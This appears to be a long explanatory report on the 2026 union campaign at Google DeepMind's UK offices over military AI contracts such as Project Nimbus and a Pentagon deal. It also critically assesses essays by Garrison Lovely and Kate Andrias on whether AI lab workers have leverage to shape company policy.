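# The DeepMind union campaign and the debate over AI lab workers' leverage

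## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. The headquarters stayed in London, and the lab has about a dozen offices across North America and Europe. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI assistant. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it is a frontier AI lab, one of the few that train the most capable general AI models.

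In May 2026, UK staff at DeepMind asked Google to recognize two trade unions. An employer that recognizes a union accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that the union bargains for a defined group of its workers, called the bargaining unit. Through collective bargaining, the employer and union then negotiate terms that apply to everyone in the unit, including non-members. Unions mostly seek recognition over pay and conditions, but the DeepMind staff's main grievance was the military use of their work. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described their bid as an attempt to form the first union at any frontier AI lab. At the start of December 2026, Google had not recognized the unions, and the staff were waiting for a ballot.

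*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 3.7% of US workers in computing and mathematical occupations are union members, compared with 10% in other industries. Steinhorn attributes the gap partly to high pay and stock options. The campaign has attracted interest well beyond Google because it bears on leverage, meaning the ability of staff to change an employer's decision by using strikes, resignations or publicity to make refusal damaging to the employer. The engineers who build an AI company's products might be among the few people who can affect what it sells to an army.

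The two unions are the Communication Workers Union (CWU), best known for representing postal and telecoms workers, and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, which organizes across many industries. DeepMind staff joined these existing national unions, although Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) mistakenly describes them as "established by UK employees". The CWU has led the campaign in public, and its DeepMind members belong to its branch for technology staff, United Tech and Allied Workers.

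### The pledge, Project Nimbus and the Pentagon deal

The dispute dates to 2018, when thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and several resigned. Google eventually gave up the contract. It also published a commitment that Nolan summarizes as a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google quietly removed that commitment from its public website in February 2025.

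The pledge's scope matters because staff now want it restored. On Nolan's wording, it ruled out weapons and one class of surveillance but left Google free to sell ordinary computing to an army. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), a press release of 20 May, describes a broader promise to keep workers' skills out of weapons and surveillance tools altogether. Readers who see only the union's summary will think Google dropped a broader pledge in 2025 than it did.

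Google already held its most disputed foreign contract, Project Nimbus, while the pledge stood. The joint program with Amazon supplies Israel with AI tools and cloud computing (rented computing power and storage). Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that the supply continued during the war in Gaza, which it says left more than 70,000 dead. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the tools go to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers.

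Management's answer to this comes from a critic, a DeepMind employee who told Computer Weekly that leadership had "repeatedly" assured staff that Israel used their work only for administrative purposes. The employee mainly challenged the relevance of this assurance, not its truth, arguing that administrative help still makes what the employee called genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things, since management is defending the kind of task and the employee objects to the customer. Better information on how the Israeli military uses Google's tools might settle whether the work is only administrative, but it would not resolve the objection to the customer.

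In the last days of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models inside classified military networks for "any lawful purpose". Most of the controversy is about those three words. An AI company can sell to an army and still forbid certain uses, but under a clause like this one the outer limit, on its face, is the law, and the customer is a government with its own lawyers and a large say in what the law permits. Engineers without clearance also cannot see what the models do on a classified network.

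Critics cited by Nolan warned that the deal could allow autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision, and mass surveillance of American citizens, with few enforceable limits. This is their interpretation of the contract, not evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini for either purpose. The staff campaign does not depend on such evidence, because its complaint is that Google gave up the power to refuse these uses.

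OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to contracts similar to Google's, Nolan reports, and only Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused. Anthropic would not allow the same two uses that worry Google's staff. In response, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defense contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a "supply chain risk". In May 2026 Anthropic was challenging that label in court.

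The episode is awkward for the DeepMind campaign. It shows that a leading lab can turn the Pentagon down, as the staff want Google to do, but also that doing so has serious consequences. Google sells far more than Anthropic does, and to far more customers, so its managers have reason to worry about those consequences.

More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. The deal also upset Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on running electricity grids more efficiently. According to Biddle, she stopped work the day after the announcement, taking a mixture of sick leave and holiday.

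### The vote

CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of union recognition in April 2026, although the union dated the vote to "earlier this month" in its 20 May release.

That figure has been reported widely and often incorrectly. Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web on 5 May that DeepMind's UK staff had voted 98% to join the CWU and Unite. But the voters were already CWU members, and they voted for the union to ask Google for voluntary recognition. Nobody had polled the rest of the staff. Nolan states this plainly in an article that Fortune updated with further details of the voting process, though the headline still says DeepMind workers voted to unionize.

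A near-unanimous yes is about what one would expect, since the voters had chosen to join a union at a company that recognizes none and were asked whether it should seek recognition. The result is good evidence that the members were united, but hardly any evidence about whether their colleagues are keen, hostile or indifferent.

When the CWU announced the result, it did not say how many people voted or how many members it had at DeepMind. If the union rounded to 98% from a more exact figure, at least 40 people voted, because a single dissenter in any smaller group would bring the figure below 97.5%. The number of voters could have been 40 or several hundred, which would represent very different campaigns.

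Google told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize" at this stage in the process. That is correct if it refers to the whole workforce, and it is compatible with everything the CWU announced. A reader who sees only one of the two statements will misjudge how far the campaign had progressed.

The union campaign began before Google's Pentagon deal, although much of the coverage presents it as a reaction to the deal. Google made the deal in the last days of April and the unions wrote to management on 5 May, but recruiting a union branch takes longer than a week. The Communication Workers Union said "unprecedented numbers" of DeepMind employees had joined over the previous months. Steinhorn, who interviewed two of the organizers anonymously, found that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One of the two had joined because of what AI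 does for authoritarian governments in general, and counted the United States among them. The organizers' anonymity was partly deliberate, as they took some of their inspiration from a Serbian student movement that had no leader or public face. The Pentagon deal probably brought in new members and certainly brought press coverage.

### The letter and the demands

The letter of 5 May asked management to recognize the CWU and Unite as the representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. The CWU shared it with the press the same day, along with a statement of what the staff wanted. Across the reports there are four demands:

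- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and by the US military;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance that Google removed in 2025;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds.

These demands would require very different concessions from Google. To end military use, it would have to break contracts with two governments, or at least let them lapse. Restoring the pledge would be a smaller concession, at least if Nolan's wording of it is right, because Google held the Nimbus contract while the pledge was in place. But Google could delete the pledge again unless a union agreement or something else with legal force backed it.

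The ethics body is the vaguest of the demands. Its power would depend on whether it could veto a contract or only advise on one, and on who appointed its members, but the campaign's short public summaries don't cover either point. One DeepMind researcher described a fairly ambitious version to Nolan, in which staff would have a seat in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions, "or even on the Alphabet board".

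A right to refuse, by contrast, would leave every contract in place. An engineer who objected to a project could step aside and a willing colleague could take over. The right would protect consciences, but it would hinder the company only if many people invoked it over the same project, or if the few who did were hard to replace.

The emphasis among these demands seems to have shifted. On 5 May the CWU put the military customers first. Its statement in Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) said the "unionising DeepMind workers are seeking an end" to Israeli and US military use. Its release two weeks later mentioned neither country's military, but did mention the dropped pledge, the ethics body and the right of moral refusal. By December the organizers were telling Steinhorn that they wanted a right to refuse in the collective agreement, above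 all for technology that would let militaries automate killing without restraint, or help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

This may only reflect how much space a press officer had or which question an interviewer asked. But it would make sense as a tactic, because a right to decline certain work looks more like an ordinary term of employment than a ban on selling to the Pentagon does.

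DeepMind employees in several countries were also considering applying pressure through in-person protests and "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve core products such as Gemini.

### From Google's refusal to the ballot

The unions gave management 10 working days to recognize them or agree to mediated talks. If management did neither, they would start the legal process for compelling recognition. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, wrote that he hoped "recourse to the statutory procedure will not prove necessary".

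DeepMind's senior leadership replied on Tuesday 19 May, the tenth working day. They refused voluntary recognition but offered to continue discussions through Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service, a public body that helps employers and unions settle disputes. The Communication Workers Union announced to the press that workers' representatives would enter recognition talks, "an historic first", and mentioned the refusal in the fourth paragraph of its announcement. Google told the press about the refusal first and then the offer of talks.

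Google's spokesperson said that the company had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", Alliance News reported. None of the four demands concerns pay, hours or holiday. According to Steinhorn's informants, DeepMind had taken the position by December that staff may bargain over things like hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Google's wording fits that position. If that view of the law prevails, the unions could win recognition but have no right to bargain over the issues they organized around.

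In May the CWU expected the talks to lead to a formal ballot of staff "in the coming months". The talks took longer than that suggests, and in November the unions moved the case to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides applications for compulsory recognition. *Future CAC Hearings* (2016), a notice that the committee keeps up to date, describes the committee as "a tribunal with judicial responsibilities" that sits in public. Part of its work is deciding who belongs in a bargaining unit. Both recognition hearings on its list in mid-October 2026 were about that, and one was between the CWU and a different employer.

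Another union story at Google, easily confused with this one, broke in the same month. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reported on 2 November that Google would let the union Prospect recruit staff at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross in London, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Prospect is not one of the two unions in the DeepMind claim, and permission to recruit in a building falls well short of recognition.

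By then the campaign had lost Liguori, one of its supporters, though the resignation seems to have helped it. Liguori quit in October over Google's military contracts and made public the lab's employment agreement for researchers, which includes a clause forbidding them to share negative opinions of DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend those clauses retroactively, and that management has since been "timid" about opposing the union. Organizers say managers had earlier argued that unions are undemocratic. These accounts all come from union supporters shortly before a vote, so they may be biased, but they are consistent with a company that wants to avoid more bad publicity.

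On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the London staff would vote "soon". Unlike the spring ballot, this one is for the whole bargaining unit, so it will be the first real measure of what DeepMind's UK employees think. According to Steinhorn, the unions win if yes votes outnumber no votes, and they would then negotiate for 1,200 employees.

Most reports from May give a figure of 1,000, and none of the reports explains the difference. The figures may be compatible. Nolan wrote "around 1,000", but a workforce of 1,200 fits both Computer Weekly's "at least 1,000" and the CWU's "over 1,000". The lab may also have hired people between May and December, or the later count may include staff whom the earlier one left out. More importantly, both numbers count the people whom the unions would represent, not the unions' members or the people behind the 98%.

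The organizers hope that more than half of the 1,200 will vote and that most of those will vote yes. Meeting their turnout target would take a little over 600 voters, and a little over 300 yes votes could then be enough to win.

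## Garrison Lovely's case that lab workers' power is near its peak

On 8 May 2026, three days after the unions wrote to Google's management, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* in his newsletter, Obsolete. Lovely is a freelancer in Brooklyn who has written cover stories for The Nation and Jacobin. His book, also called *Obsolete*, came out that September, and its publisher, OR Books, says it offers a plan for deciding AI's future democratically. He thinks the AI industry's main goal is to replace human workers, which he opposes, and he welcomed the DeepMind campaign as a sign that the industry's own staff were starting to resist.

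The essay is short and informal. Lovely doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. The researchers who train frontier models are, for now, nearly irreplaceable.
2. AI companies abandon their voluntary promises when keeping them becomes costly.
3. Open letters and protests no longer stop the contracts that staff oppose.
4. Organized staff can make it more expensive for a company to give in to the government than to resist it.
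5. AI companies are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, researchers will lose their leverage first and everyone else will lose theirs later.

Lovely concludes that AI workers should decide what to do with their leverage while they have it. He cites their pay, which he says can reach a billion dollars, as evidence that they are scarce. He also contrasts Google's responses to staff protest. It decided not to renew its Project Maven contract in 2019, but signed the Pentagon deal despite staff letters.

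Lovely thinks the Pentagon deal is dangerous partly because of what US law already permits. He quotes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the military can legally buy data on citizens, including their GPS locations, from commercial vendors and use AI to profile those citizens' movements and loyalties. Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analyzing bulk data. He was a party to the dispute, so this is one side's account. But if he is right about the law, a contract for "any lawful purpose" would not by itself rule out such profiling.

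### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Most of Lovely's evidence concerns broken promises. He says any AI company would illustrate the point, and he chooses DeepMind.

Lovely begins in 2014, when Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Drawing on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he writes that the founders turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much. They felt that Mark Zuckerberg did not share their ethical concerns, and he had refused to guarantee that an independent ethics board would oversee their technology. Google accepted two conditions: no military would ever use DeepMind's technology, and an independent board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) the lab built. AGI roughly means an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

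Other reporting supports Lovely's account of the conditions. TIME reported in August 2024 that the lab's leaders had obtained a promise against military and surveillance use. Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, described the military ban as a clause in the contract. In a companion interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo asked Hassabis about that contract, and he did not dispute that it existed. 9to5Google's summary of a 2019 magazine profile, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, supports Lovely on the board. The profile identified an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Google and DeepMind signed the year before the sale. The board was to have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

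The founders' reasons for choosing Google are less clear. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis extensively for a biography, told a different story at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. He said Hassabis visited Zuckerberg mainly to get a backup plan and hurry Google along. Over dinner, Zuckerberg was as thrilled by augmented reality and 3D printing as he was by AI, and Hassabis decided that the enthusiasm meant little. Hassabis later sold to Google for £400 million. In describing the dinner, Mallaby mentioned no quarrel over an ethics board.

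The founders may well have had several reasons, so both accounts could be true. If Mallaby's is closer to the truth, they sacrificed less for their principles than Lovely suggests. That would weaken Lovely's argument only slightly, because it depends on what Google promised and whether the company kept its word.

### The ethics board and the attempt to break away

Lovely writes that the ethics board met only once, in 2015. Its members included Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on threats to human survival. TIME also reports a single meeting and says Google replaced the board with its AI Principles, a company-wide policy adopted in 2018. The policy was a poor substitute for what the founders had negotiated, because it did not rule out military customers and let Google build potentially harmful technology if Google itself judged that the benefits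 substantially outweighed the risks.

Lovely cites a New York Times report that by 2017 DeepMind's founders were worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. According to the Times, Google responded by raising the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

TIME dates a failed bid for more autonomy to 2021. The two dates probably mark the beginning and end of one long negotiation. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, reports that the founders had wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the effort was over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's work, but most of its members would be senior Google executives.

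Lovely uses DeepMind's attempt to break away from Google as an example of a failed promise, but it also counts against his claim about scarcity. If being hard to replace gave people power over company policy, DeepMind's founders should have had plenty of it. They got more money but failed to take the laboratory out of Google's control.

Lovely could reply that the founders bargained in private, and that a union with public ethical demands would be harder to buy off. That's plausible, but union members like higher pay too, and Google can afford to offer it. If a raise is enough to keep staff who object to a contract, the company can keep the contract as well.

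### How the ban on military use disappeared

Lovely writes that DeepMind took about a decade to abandon its commitment on military work. He notes that in April 2024 TIME discovered Google was providing cloud computing to Israel's military, and that in early 2025 Google removed a section on harmful uses from its AI policy.

This account merges two promises. The 2014 clause ruled out all military use of DeepMind's technology, while the 2018 principles applied to all of Google but ruled out only weapons and certain surveillance. In the profile, Perrigo writes that the 2014 protection "quietly disappeared" over several corporate restructurings, but gives no date. It must have stopped being effective by 2024, when TIME found that Google was selling DeepMind technology to militaries as part of its cloud software. So the ban on all military use had already gone when Google publicly dropped the weaker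 2018 promise in 2025.

In the blog post announcing the change, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate on AI that "supports national security" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

The separate history of the 2014 clause supports Lovely's point more strongly than his own argument does. He calls promises with nothing behind them "marketing", but this promise was in a contract and still lapsed. One likely reason is that Google had bought the other party to the contract, so the people with the most reason to insist on the clause were now Google employees. A union would remain separate from the company and could insist on promises made to it.

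Staff also received assurances that did not last. In June 2024 Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to notes that TIME reviewed. Google deleted its public commitment eight months later. A former employee's essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says senior managers insisted that Google would not sign the Pentagon deal. Google then signed it, with restrictions that the essay calls weaker than OpenAI's.

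Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. Lovely allows that Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind, but also suggests that he may have traded his principles for continued influence. An outsider can't tell which is true, but the premise doesn't depend on his motive, because staff lose the protection of a promise whether its maker sincerely changes his mind or breaks it for gain.

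Lovely's premise holds only as a tendency. He admits exceptions, mainly Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. One commenter on *Why I left Google DeepMind* attributes that refusal to Anthropic's legal structure, which the commenter says gives the final say to a small group of independent trustees. If that is the explanation, a similar structure might be an alternative to a union, and it would be close to what DeepMind's founders had wanted from Google.

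### Whether organizing can raise the cost

Lovely thinks it was always a mistake to rely on individual consciences. His example is Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who posted during Anthropic's dispute that mass surveillance violates the US Constitution. Dean was probably among the hardest people for Google to replace, yet according to Lovely he stayed silent about Google's own deal.

Lovely's alternative is the union, and the main tactic he describes is the research strike. In the plan he quotes from the Guardian, strikers would keep making smaller updates to hide what they were withholding.

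The secrecy would protect the strikers, but a company can't respond to pressure it hasn't noticed. If Gemini improved more slowly than expected, managers might blame the research itself or a shortage of computing power. The strike would work as a bargaining tool only once the union announced it, and managers would then know what to look for.

There is more evidence that staff pressure can change a company's decisions than that a union can. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been "very direct", and had worked by making controversial projects too much trouble to continue. Google's retreat from Project Maven fits that description, but the employees who brought it about had no recognized union. Lovely gives no example of organized staff at a frontier lab changing a contract, and there was probably none to find, since the DeepMind bid was the first of its kind. His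 remark that AI workers are "finally starting" to use their power also relies on the common misreading of the April ballot.

### The objection that a rival will take the contract

Lovely raises the objection that if Google dropped the Pentagon deal, OpenAI or SpaceX (which now owns xAI) could do the work. He replies that workers at those companies also have leverage and may not want to help build a surveillance state. He adds that examples and precedents have "immense power".

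Lovely's own essay contains good evidence for the objection. When Google gave up Project Maven, the data-analysis company Palantir took it over, and the Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI on classified work through Maven. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI stepped in. Lovely lists six companies besides Google that agreed to classified work for any lawful use. The Pentagon needs only one capable supplier, so his reply about rivals' workers succeeds only if staff at every capable supplier resist effectively.

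They are a long way from that. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees but only a little over 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn in December that AI workers in the United States seemed to worry more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts, and thought that worry might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee also said some Anthropic staff were warming to the idea of organizing, partly over corporate governance that could concentrate power.

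The record on precedent is more mixed. Anthropic's refusal was a very prominent example, and Google signed anyway. But the refusal did affect Google's staff. One DeepMind union supporter told the Guardian that the government's feud with Anthropic had helped show that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner". So far the example has influenced employees much more than executives, as Lovely's theory would predict, but it hasn't changed a contract.

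Hassabis has used a form of the same objection to defend Google's change of policy. In February 2025 he told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, that there were now "tons of models available", Chinese and Western, open and proprietary, and that much of the technology had become a commodity. He repeated the point to Perrigo two months later. Lovely quotes the geopolitical part of Hassabis's answer to Perrigo but omits the part about widely available models, which bears directly on Lovely's argument.

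But Hassabis also told Perrigo that DeepMind was the best in the world at some things, such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and had a moral duty to help with them. If he is right, staff have more leverage in those areas than in ones where the Pentagon could get equivalent technology from another company, because their refusal would leave the military with something worse. But his examples are defensive, and engineers who object to automated killing may not object to working on them.

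The objection is strongest when the staff's aim is to prevent a military use altogether. An engineer who mainly wants no part in the work has a reason to refuse even if another company takes the contract.

### High now and falling soon

The title of Lovely's essay makes two claims, that AI workers' power is high and that it will soon decline. Either could be true without the other, since researchers might stay very powerful for decades or might be losing power that was never great.

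Lovely's evidence on pay shows that lab workers' market value is high, but not that they have power over company policy. Current and former employees told Nolan that their leverage had eroded since 2018, as layoffs and cost-cutting weakened workers across the tech sector. Lovely's own premise that protest methods that once influenced Google no longer do implies much the same. By that measure, workers' power peaked in 2018. His title makes more sense if "power" means what researchers could achieve by collectively withholding their work, which they have not tried.

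Senior researchers can win favorable terms for themselves. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Dean and several colleagues were leaving to start a company and that Google would invest in it. (Hassabis, the other executive Lovely criticizes by name, was moving from chief executive to chairman of DeepMind.) But nothing in the report suggests that Dean's departure gave anyone a say over military contracts.

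The predicted decline depends on AI research being automated. Lovely calls this the industry's "Holy Grail" because it would let companies replace their most expensive workers with computer chips. He mentions talk that it could happen in 2026 and expects it to take longer, but gives no date. Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that an AI able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away". Without a date, the claim that workers' power is near its peak is hard to test, and a researcher deciding whether to risk a career on a union would want to know whether that power will last one year or ten.

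Leverage might also shrink before automation is complete. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, describes a man whose colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, because Claude can solve technical problems in minutes that might have taken well over an hour of discussion a few years ago. He still has his job, but he feels "more or less fungible". This anecdote is about one workplace, but it shows how a person's standing can fall while the employer still needs people.

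Lovely applies the same reasoning to the rest of society, predicting that everyone else's leverage will decline after the lab workers' does. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that citizens had won democracy partly because they could withhold their labor, and that AGI might take this power from them. Hassabis answered, "Maybe," and added that society might have to evolve toward something better than democracy.

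Lovely thinks staff have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he does not expect them to turn the companies away from full automation, which is what the companies want most. He looks to a mobilization of society as a whole for that. If he is right, lab workers can use their leverage on other things but probably can't stop their employers from eliminating it through automation. Any gains would have to outlast that leverage, which is a reason to seek binding agreements or legislation over another voluntary pledge.

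Some DeepMind staff have reached the same conclusion. They told Steinhorn in December 2026 that the time to unionize was now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too. A deadline helps organizers shortly before a vote, but the staff's argument improves on Lovely's in one respect, because it concerns what companies can claim. Managers who believe that AI will soon do the research may stop making concessions well before it can.

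## Kate Andrias's case that organized AI workers can protect the public

On 18 May 2026, ten days after Lovely's essay, the New York Times published *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* by Kate Andrias, a professor of constitutional and labor law at Columbia Law School. Like Lovely, she starts with the DeepMind vote and wrongly describes it as a decision by the UK workforce to unionize. But she focuses more on what the public could gain if AI workers organized than on what the workers themselves stand to lose.

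Andrias bases her argument on AI workers' knowledge and bargaining power. The engineers who write the code and train the models see dangers before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. They are also, in her words, "expensive to hire, expensive to train and difficult to replace", so their employers can't easily ignore them. If they act together, they can turn what they know into obligations on a whole industry. Without bargaining power they could only issue warnings, and they might use that power only to raise their salaries if they didn't know about the dangers.

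Andrias wants workers to share in decisions about which AI systems a company builds, which customers get them and for what purposes, so that executives and investors don't decide alone. She doesn't propose giving workers a veto, or explain how to weigh their views against those of an elected government.

She also doesn't say when the workers' power ends. She mentions tech workers who fear for their jobs and employers who use their staff's expertise to train replacements, but she treats automation as a grievance that might lead people to organize, without considering that it might leave them with nothing to bargain with.

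The British think tank IPPR also wants workers to have more power over AI. In *Strike while AI is hot*, it calls on the government to make employers consult their staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing AI at work. That would help people whose employers use AI. Andrias is writing about the far smaller number who make it, and she argues that by organizing they can also protect the public.

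### Why so few tech workers belong to unions

Tech workers have won some union campaigns since 2018. Andrias lists Google contract workers in Pittsburgh, the staff of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the Alphabet Workers Union and the technology staff of the New York Times. But she says this organizing "has not scaled". As evidence, she notes that 6% of private-sector workers belong to unions, and only 1.3% in professional and technical services, although nearly 70% of Americans approve of unions.

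All three figures are right. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) gives official 2025 rates of 5.9% and 1.3%. The approval figure matches Gallup's *Labor Union Approval Relatively Steady at 68% in U.S.*, its latest poll when she wrote. Gallup (2026) found 71% approval that August.

The 1.3% figure is a poor measure of tech workers, though, because it covers an industry category that includes law and accountancy firms and excludes programmers who work for banks. The bureau's count by occupation, which gives the 3.7% that Steinhorn cites, is more useful. Of the 6.5 million people in computer and mathematical jobs in 2025, about 239,000 were union members and 4.4% were covered by union contracts.

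Steinhorn's comparison rate of 10%, though, covers all American employees, including government workers, about a third of whom are in unions. The private-sector rate of 5.9% is a fairer comparison, though an imperfect one because the 3.7% includes some government programmers. Using it makes the gap much smaller, so most of the puzzle is about Americans in general, who like unions but mostly don't belong to them.

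Educated, well-paid people don't dislike unions more than others do, either. In Gallup's August poll, 75% of college graduates and 73% of people with household incomes above $100,000 approved of unions. But approving of unions doesn't commit anyone to act. Axios' *Record 47% of Americans want more powerful unions* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans in the same poll wanted unions to have more influence.

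Andrias puts more weight on US labor law than on culture in explaining tech's low union membership. The law lets employers delay recognition for months or years and barely penalizes them for firing organizers illegally. The usual cultural explanation is that tech workers see themselves as professionals on the same side as management, believe in their companies' missions, and are paid well. The national figures support Andrias, because membership is low across the private sector, so the cause probably isn't specific to tech.

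Pay may explain some of the remaining gap. Among all full-time workers in 2025, the median union member earned $1,404 a week and the median non-union worker $1,174. In computer and mathematical jobs, the median was lower for union members, at $1,665 compared with $2,045 for non-union workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its earnings comparisons don't control for many other differences, and unionized programmers may work for employers that pay less. Still, a software engineer would see no obvious financial reason in these figures to join a union.

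### How ethical protest can lead to a union

Andrias says recent research suggests that tech workers' culture can also help them organize. Many chose the career partly because they thought technology could benefit society, so they feel betrayed when an employer builds drone targeting systems or supports immigration enforcement.

She names no study, but her description closely matches Tan, Luka and Mazo's *Unlikely Organizers* (2025). They used an original dataset to compare social activism at tech companies, which concerns the effects of a company's work on the world, with labor activism, which concerns basic economic matters such as pay. Periods of intense social activism came first, and in their regression analysis, social activism made labor activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. They argue that protesting together creates solidarity among employees and brings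 them into conflict with management, and that the two together push professionals towards labor organizing.

Google's history looks much like this, with years of letters and protests before the DeepMind union bid. But the finding gives Andrias's case limited support, because ethical protest in the data led to activism over ordinary workplace issues. A union that starts by objecting to drones and ends up negotiating salaries would fit that pattern and do little for the public. DeepMind's organizers have kept their ethical demands so far.

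Other research offers more support for the cultural explanation. For *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 US tech organizers at 28 workplaces. They argue that Silicon Valley's faith in individual talent discourages organizing because it leads workers to see success as a personal achievement. They add that foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer take a bigger risk by speaking out. All the interviewees were already organizers, so the study can't show how common their views are.

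A book by the sociologist Robert Dorschel, reviewed in *The Social Codes and Class Identity of Tech Workers*, is more discouraging. Dorschel interviewed data scientists and designers in the United States and Germany and found plenty of sincere social criticism, but the review describes their response as "inactive activism". Moral concerns shared among colleagues seem to help organizing once it starts, but they don't seem to make it likely to start.

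### The Hollywood agreements as a model

Andrias's main example of what organized workers can do about AI is Hollywood, where writers and actors used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on scripts, voices and likenesses.

The writers got their first AI terms in 2023, after a strike that lasted 148 days, according to Screen Daily. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), explains in *Know Your Rights* that AI does not count as a writer under those terms. A studio can't hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that person as the script's first writer. The 2026 contract, which runs until May 2030, keeps these protections. It also requires companies to tell the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system, according to WGA (2026). The union can then ask to discuss the license,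 including payment for writers, but can't block it.

The actors' 2026 contract is stricter. Producers who want to use a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated actor not modeled on a real one, must show that it adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human union member and a digital copy of one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to an arbitrator and seek damages that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

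The Hollywood contracts set enforceable limits on how companies use AI, and no legislature had to act first. Andrias writes that worker power can "reshape an industry's obligations to the public", but these contracts mostly reshaped the studios' obligations to writers and actors, though audiences may benefit as a side effect. DeepMind's staff want a say in which governments their employer sells to, which is further from a union's ordinary business than protecting a writer's credit or an actor's face.

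Hollywood's unions also have an advantage that AI workers lack, because one body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, negotiates for the major studios together. A studio that accepts limits on AI therefore knows its main competitors are accepting them too. A contract with Google would bind only Google. Lovely faced the objection that a rival would take the Pentagon's business, but that objection hardly arises when all the rivals sign the same agreement.

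A closer precedent may be the union contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the contract says AI should support workers, not replace them, and requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools. Axios also reports that staff at the news outlet Politico took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools it had introduced without the union's permission, and that management dismantled the tools.

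Those contracts cover the AI a company uses on its own staff, and none of them restricts what a company sells. Similar terms might still work for sales. If Google had to notify a union before signing a military contract, and an arbitrator could award damages when it didn't, staff would have a much firmer commitment than the 2018 pledge. Whether a union could get such a clause depends partly on what the law lets it bargain over.

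### How many AI workers are alarmed

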